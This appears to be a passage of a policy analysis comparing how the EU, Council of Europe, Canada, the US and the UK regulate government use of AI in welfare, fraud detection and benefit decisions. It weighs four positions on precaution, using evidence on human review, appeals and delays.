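Robodebt would have fallen outside several of these rules because it was too simple to count as AI. The EU and the Council of Europe's convention define AI by its ability to infer how to produce an output, and this definition does not normally cover software that only follows rules written by people. The American memorandum explicitly excludes such software.

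| Rules | Would they cover income averaging? | When officials reassess a system | When the rules come up for review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe recommendation | Yes | At regular milestones and during use | Regularly, with no set interval |
| Council of Europe convention | Probably not | Repeatedly, with no set interval | States report within two years of joining, then periodically |
| Canadian directive | Probably | On a schedule the department sets, and after significant changes | Every two years, next around June 2027 |
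| US memorandum M-25-21 | Probably not | On a schedule set in the impact assessment; waivers every year | Every two years, next by April 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Probably not | When the assessment goes out of date | First report on the whole Act by August 2029 |

Narrow definitions spare officials from doing paperwork for every spreadsheet, but they also give an agency a reason to choose crude software, which needs no assessment, over a more accurate model that does. Canada avoids most of this problem by asking whether a system replaces or assists an official's judgement, regardless of the technology. An agency that wanted to automate debt collection would then face the same questions whether it used a frontier model or simple arithmetic.

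## How strict precaution should be for public-sector AI

People disagree about what a government agency should have to do before it starts using an AI system. Hardly anyone in this debate wants governments to use AI without rules or to stop using it altogether. There are four main positions, and each rests partly on factual claims that evidence can support or weaken.

### Suspend the use until safeguards exist

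In September 2021 Michelle Bachelet, then the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, called for a moratorium on the sale and use of AI systems that pose a serious risk to human rights, until adequate safeguards were in place. She also called for a ban on any application that could not be used in line with human rights law. Her argument assumes that current law has serious gaps, and that people can do without these systems while governments close those gaps.

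Agerbak of the Public Law Project, a British legal charity, gives a reason to be stricter with the state than with companies: government bodies can deport people, fine them, lock them up and take their children into care. When the British government proposed to "test and learn" before passing any AI law, Agerbak said this meant "hurt first, fix later".

Governments have mostly banned particular practices instead of declaring a general moratorium. The EU prohibits social scoring, and several American jurisdictions had already banned police use of facial recognition when Bachelet spoke, according to *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021). Detroit's experience with facial recognition is a good argument for such a ban. Its police chief admitted that the city's system was wrong 96% of the time, and the police used it almost entirely to investigate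 Black suspects.

A general moratorium is harder to defend because, like the pause in AI training that the 2023 open letter proposed, it has no clear end. The condition for lifting it, "adequate safeguards", could mean almost anything.

### Make the agency prove its case

Many policies let a government use an algorithm as long as a person stays involved. Green surveyed 41 of them. Twenty restrict fully automated decisions, fourteen emphasize the official's discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. Green argues that none of these approaches works reliably, because people are bad at judging an algorithm's output, and that the policies do harm by making a poor system look safe. They also let an agency's leaders blame the caseworker who accepted the recommendation.

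Green would replace these policies with a two-stage procedure. An agency that wants to use an algorithm for high-stakes decisions first writes a justification, with evidence that the algorithm suits the task and improves officials' decisions. The agency then publishes the justification and may not use the algorithm until a democratic review approves it.

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, want a similar rule for systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future and then make decisions about that person. They went through 387 reports, articles and web pages, compiled 47 examples and examined eight influential ones, such as a tool that predicts which defendants will reoffend before trial. They found seven recurring flaws:

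- A correct prediction can still lead to a bad decision. A court that sets high bail because it expects a new offence may make that offence more likely.
- Developers predict what they can measure. One American health tool predicted patients' costs instead of their needs, although people with poor access to care cost less.
- The people a system assesses differ from those in its training data. In some places that used one bail tool, violent reoffending was less than a tenth as common as in the data, so courts detained too many people.
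- Much of what happens in a person's life is unpredictable. The company Epic claimed that its sepsis model would rank a patient who developed sepsis above one who didn't at least 76% of the time. A later study put the figure at 63%, where guessing would get 50%.
- A system can work worse for some groups than for others, and statistical corrections do not remove the underlying inequality.
- A proper appeals process uses up much of the money that automation was supposed to save.
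- People adapt to the score. A proposed formula for allocating kidneys would have rewarded patients whose own kidneys failed early.

Wang and colleagues conclude that such systems are illegitimate by default unless the developer can explain how a system avoids the flaws. Kapoor and Narayanan reject precaution against unprecedented AI catastrophes, but they can support it here without contradicting themselves because this argument relies on a record of failures.

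One objection is that officials also make poor forecasts, rely on crude indicators and treat some groups worse than others. The listed flaws show that these systems often fall short of what their sellers promise, but not that they are worse than the people they replace. And if the flaws are as hard to fix as Wang and colleagues believe, few developers could meet the burden of proof, so the default would amount to a ban.

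### Scale the duties to the impact

Canada's four impact levels, the EU's high-risk category and the "high-impact" category in the American memorandum of April 2025 all follow a third approach, in which the requirements for a system increase with how much it can affect people. According to GovCIO Media's *White House Releases New Memos on AI Acquisition, Innovation*, agencies handle accountability under the memorandum through their existing IT processes, to avoid extra bureaucracy.

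Scaling precautions to a system's impact assumes that officials can judge that impact before they use the system. This is doubtful when an agency scores its own systems, as in Canada. It also assumes that the duties for the highest-impact systems protect people. A common duty is to have a human make the final decision, a safeguard Green considers unreliable.

Supporters of the other positions also accept some scaling of precaution to risk. Bachelet's moratorium covers only serious risks, Green's procedure covers only high-stakes decisions, and the critics of procedure ask for rules that fit the risk. They disagree about where to set the threshold and what an agency must do above it.

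### Watch for procedure that blocks useful tools

In November 2023 the White House published draft rules under which any AI that affected a government benefit or service might need public consultation, a way to opt out and a separate human appeal. Law professors Daniel Ho of Stanford and Nicholas Bagley of the University of Michigan criticized the draft in an opinion article that the trade site Postal Times reposted as *Runaway bureaucracy could make common uses of AI worse, even mail delivery*.

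Ho and several former officials made the fuller case in a letter from Stanford RegLab (2023), a research group that works with government agencies. They supported much of the draft, including its requirement to test systems in real conditions. But they objected to applying the same minimum procedures to software that scans a paper form, searches a file for evidence or spots mistakes in a draft decision. They feared that agencies would give up on such tools, and that people who depend on the most outdated benefit systems would lose the most.

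The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, shares some of this worry. Its *How artificial intelligence is accelerating the digital government journey* lists "risks of inaction" among five kinds of risk specific to governments, alongside ethical risks, operational risks, exclusion and public resistance. In the OECD's 2023 survey, 70% of countries had used AI to improve their internal processes, but only 33% had used it to improve how they design and carry out policy. Even so, the OECD says governments have a special responsibility to limit harm in policing, immigration, welfare and fraud prevention.

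American policy has since moved towards Ho's position. Lawfare reports that the 2025 memorandum keeps some of the earlier safeguards for agencies but makes using AI to improve services the default.

### Better than what?

The case against heavy procedure depends on how bad the existing process is. Stanford RegLab reports that human decisions about eligibility for food assistance in the United States contain errors 44% of the time. This figure comes from a federal measure of refusals and terminations that also counts procedural mistakes, such as a defective notice, so it does not mean that 44% of applicants get the wrong answer. Still, a process with that record is a poor safety standard, and a rule that covers only the software will miss the faults in the existing process.

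The existing process is the right comparison for deciding whether a system would improve matters, but the comparison has to consider the types of error as well as the total. Suppose officials make 100 mistakes in every 1,000 decisions, half of them wrongful refusals and half wrongful payments. If software makes 80 mistakes and 70 of them are wrongful refusals, it reduces total errors by a fifth but wrongly turns away 40% more people.

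An agency also can't rely on the developer's accuracy figures, as Epic's customers discovered. Officials may ignore a good recommendation or follow a bad one, so the agency has to compare the whole process with and without the tool. RegLab and the US Department of Labor have done this by randomly assigning the use of an AI system in examining claims. Green demands evidence that an algorithm improves officials' decisions, which would require much the same experiment. Ho, Wang, Kapoor, Barocas and Narayanan have since co-written a paper with 30 others, *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025), so the two camps do not disagree much on method.

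The remaining disagreement is about values, so measuring bias will not settle it. RegLab would let agencies use a biased tool if it is less biased than the current process. Refusing such a tool would leave more discrimination in place and more people worse off. Someone who regards equal treatment as a right can object that a government may not knowingly adopt a discriminatory system, however bad the old one was.

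### What a delay costs

Before the COVID-19 pandemic, American states paid 97% of unemployment claims on time. When claims surged, the rate fell below 60%, according to RegLab. A family without wages cannot easily wait, so an agency that withholds a tool that would speed up payments also does harm. These figures do not show that AI would have prevented the delays.

Suppose an agency receives 10,000 applications a month and has an AI tool that would cut the wait from 90 days to 60. If the agency reviews the tool for six months before using it, 60,000 people each wait an extra 30 days, or 1.8 million days in total. Now suppose the tool would have wrongly refused an extra 1% of them, and each of those 600 people would have needed 300 days to win an appeal. Those appeals would have taken 180,000 days in total, a tenth of the delay caused by the review.

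If half of the 600 don't appeal and each loses ten years of benefit, the total rises to almost 1.2 million days, which changes the result. The comparison also covers only six months, but a fault that the review would have found could keep producing wrong refusals for years.

Adding up days of waiting counts a one-month wait for ten people the same as a ten-month wait for one. Many people would consider the ten-month wait worse, because a household can often borrow enough to cover a month but not most of a year. An agency can partly avoid this choice by letting the tool approve clear cases while the agency tests how it handles refusals.

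### Whether human reviewers catch errors

Most of the experiments Green reviewed are discouraging. Police officers in London who checked matches from a live facial recognition system believed about three times as many as were correct. Judges in several American jurisdictions often overrode algorithms, but mainly to detain people the algorithms would have released. Training reduced but did not eliminate people's tendency to defer to a machine, and explanations sometimes made them trust wrong advice more.

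Some evidence suggests that people do not always defer to algorithms. Child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their algorithm's errors. In three Dutch experiments, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) found that people followed an algorithm's advice no more readily than a human expert's. The last experiment tested civil servants, soon after the childcare benefits scandal had made them more alert to the danger of relying on algorithms.

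The widest overview, a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to help when the person was better at the task than the AI, and to hurt when the AI was better.

It gets harder for reviewers to reduce the total number of errors as systems improve. Suppose a system gets 50 of 1,000 cases wrong, and reviewers correct 60% of its errors but also spoil 3% of its correct decisions. They fix 30 cases and spoil about 28, so the total barely falls. If a better system gets only 10 cases wrong, the same reviewers fix 6 and spoil about 30, so the number of errors more than triples.

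Human review can still be useful. An agency could let reviewers overturn refusals but not approvals, so that their mistakes would cost the state money rather than deprive a claimant of income. Reviewers also do better when they make a preliminary decision before seeing the machine's answer. Green accepts that design changes like this may help but wants an agency to show that its own version works, which is a reasonable demand given the experiments.

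### Whether people can get a decision reversed in time

Supporters of lighter rules expect existing appeals processes to correct mistakes. Stanford RegLab argues that a separate appeal against the AI would duplicate these processes, which is a fair point where they are quick. But an appeal only helps people who know that something went wrong and can afford to contest it. If half of the people who are wrongly refused file an appeal and 80% of them win, 60% of the wrong refusals still stand.

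According to Agerbak, by 2023 Britain's Department for Work and Pensions had suspended benefits for hundreds of thousands of people after AI-supported decisions. It gave them little or no information about why the system might have flagged them, so they had nothing specific to rebut. Even claimants who eventually get their money back may have lost their homes in the meantime.

The right precaution depends less on the technology than on when a decision takes effect. A false alarm about a benefit claim causes the claimant some worry and paperwork if the agency keeps paying until an official has established the facts, but it can lead to eviction if the agency stops paying at once. An agency that cannot offer a fast appeal therefore has good reason to delay the consequences of its decisions, and a weak case for avoiding stricter checks before launch.

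### The British committee's recommendations

On September 14, 2026, the British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, which addresses several of these questions. After an inquiry of more than a year, the committee concluded that existing law leaves people without proper protection or redress. Its evidence about public bodies included profiling of prisoners that disproportionately affects Black and minority ethnic people.

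According to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' summary, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), British regulators cannot test AI systems before release or stop the release of a dangerous one. Developers work with the AI Security Institute voluntarily, and the institute has no statutory powers.

The committee wants an AI Bill that combines three of the four positions. The bill would ban some uses outright, after a public consultation on the list. Other systems that pose a high risk to human rights would need approval before anyone provided or deployed them (Rijo, 2026, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*). The remaining duties would scale with the risk and with each organisation's role, and a single independent regulator would oversee all this. The committee noted that public bodies already use AI to detect benefit fraud, predict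 crime and identify faces in public places (Rijo, 2026).

The committee also agrees with Green that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop does not amount to meaningful involvement. It tries to address the concern about procedure by promising lighter duties for low-risk systems, but its examples, such as shopping and planning social events, are too clear-cut to help a welfare office decide whether a tool that summarises medical evidence is high-risk.

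In both the Dutch and Australian scandals, the state largely judged its own systems. Prior approval by an outside body would address this problem, but only if ministers could not overrule the regulator when their own departments wanted a system. In *Data and Democracy*, a paper for the campaign organisation Open Rights Group, Mackenzie-Gray Scott calls for a regulator independent of government and industry and accountable to Parliament. The regulator would also need enough staff, or its backlog would keep benefit applicants waiting.

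The government had two months to reply to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026). Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, had argued in evidence to the committee in February that existing law already covers AI in the public sector. Nine days after the report was published, Narayan (2026) told a different committee that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". The deadline passed on November 14. In Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), published on December 1, campaigners and researchers complained that no response had appeared. Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* also notes that the deadline passed "with no commitments".

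### Three systems compared

The table applies the four positions to a model that reads addresses on mail, a score that ranks welfare claimants by their risk of fraud, and a chatbot that drafts benefit decisions for an official to sign.

| Position | Mail-sorting model | Fraud-risk score | Chatbot that drafts decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend until safeguards exist | Use it | Suspend it if the agency cannot explain or correct its flags | Suspend it if claimants cannot challenge the reasons |
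| Prove the case first | No special proof | Show that it is fair and beats other ways of choosing cases | Show that officials decide better with it |
| Scale the duties | Lowest level | High level | High level, perhaps lower for letters that only confirm a payment |
| Avoid needless procedure | No opt-out or separate appeal | Depends on what follows a flag | Test it in real use and rely on existing appeals |

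There is almost no disagreement about **the mail-sorting model**. It does not assess people, and most of its mistakes delay mail by a few days. Stanford RegLab used it as an extreme example of what the draft American rules might cover, because the Postal Service cannot let people opt out of a technology it has used since 1965. The service delivers more than 400 million items a day, so if senders opted out for one item in a thousand, staff would have to sort more than 400,000 by hand. Nobody was arguing for hand-sorting, and the dispute was about how the White House had worded a definition.

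The same document-scanning technology needs more care in a benefits office. If it reads a monthly income of $180 as $780, the claimant may lose the benefit. The risk depends on what the agency does with the text, although RegLab wants to treat document scanning as a low-risk tool. Showing claimants the scanned figures and asking them to confirm them would catch many such errors and cost far less than a full impact assessment.

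The fraud-risk score divides people most. Suppose 2% of a million claimants are committing fraud, and the score flags 60% of them along with 5% of the honest claimants. It flags 12,000 fraudsters and 49,000 honest people. Supporters can correctly say that about one flag in five is right, ten times the rate from picking claimants at random, and critics can correctly say that about four in five of the people flagged have done nothing wrong.

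Some of what they dispute is factual. The agency can choose a share of its investigations at random to measure how common fraud is and whether the score detects it equally well in every group. Without random checks, a model trained on past investigations partly reflects whom officials used to suspect. Wang and colleagues' objection about measuring the wrong thing applies directly here, although a score that detects false statements in current claims does not strictly predict the future.

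The consequences of a flag matter more than the score's accuracy. If a flag only moves a file up the queue for an official to read, the score resembles the sorting tools that RegLab wants to protect. If a flag stops payment, 49,000 honest households lose their income while they wait. A government could reasonably allow the first use after a trial and ban the second. People with different values would still disagree about how many honest claimants the government may investigate to catch one fraudster. Some would also object to singling out people because they resemble past offenders, even if every investigation were polite and quick.

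The chatbot formally leaves the decision with an official, so its safety depends heavily on how well the official reviews its drafts. A fluent draft that already includes reasons is easy to sign. If an official needs 40 minutes to decide a case alone and 35 to check a draft properly, the agency saves only five minutes per case. Managers who expect to save 30 are in effect asking officials to check less.

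An agency can test how well its officials review a chatbot's drafts before it relies on the chatbot. It could plant drafts with known errors among real ones and count how many the officials catch, or assign the chatbot to some offices at random and compare the results on appeal. It could also have officials write the drafts and use software to check them for missing evidence. RegLab describes a similar tool at the Social Security Administration that looks for errors in draft decisions. Officials would then form their own view before seeing the software's output, and a false alarm would take a few minutes to resolve.

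If the trials showed that the chatbot made fewer mistakes than officials, those who worry about needless procedure would want to use it widely, and those who demand proof would have much of what they asked for. Some people would still want an official to decide, because they think a claimant is owed a judgement from someone who can take account of unusual circumstances and answer for the result. Others would say that a claimant with no income is owed the right decision quickly, whether or not an official makes it.
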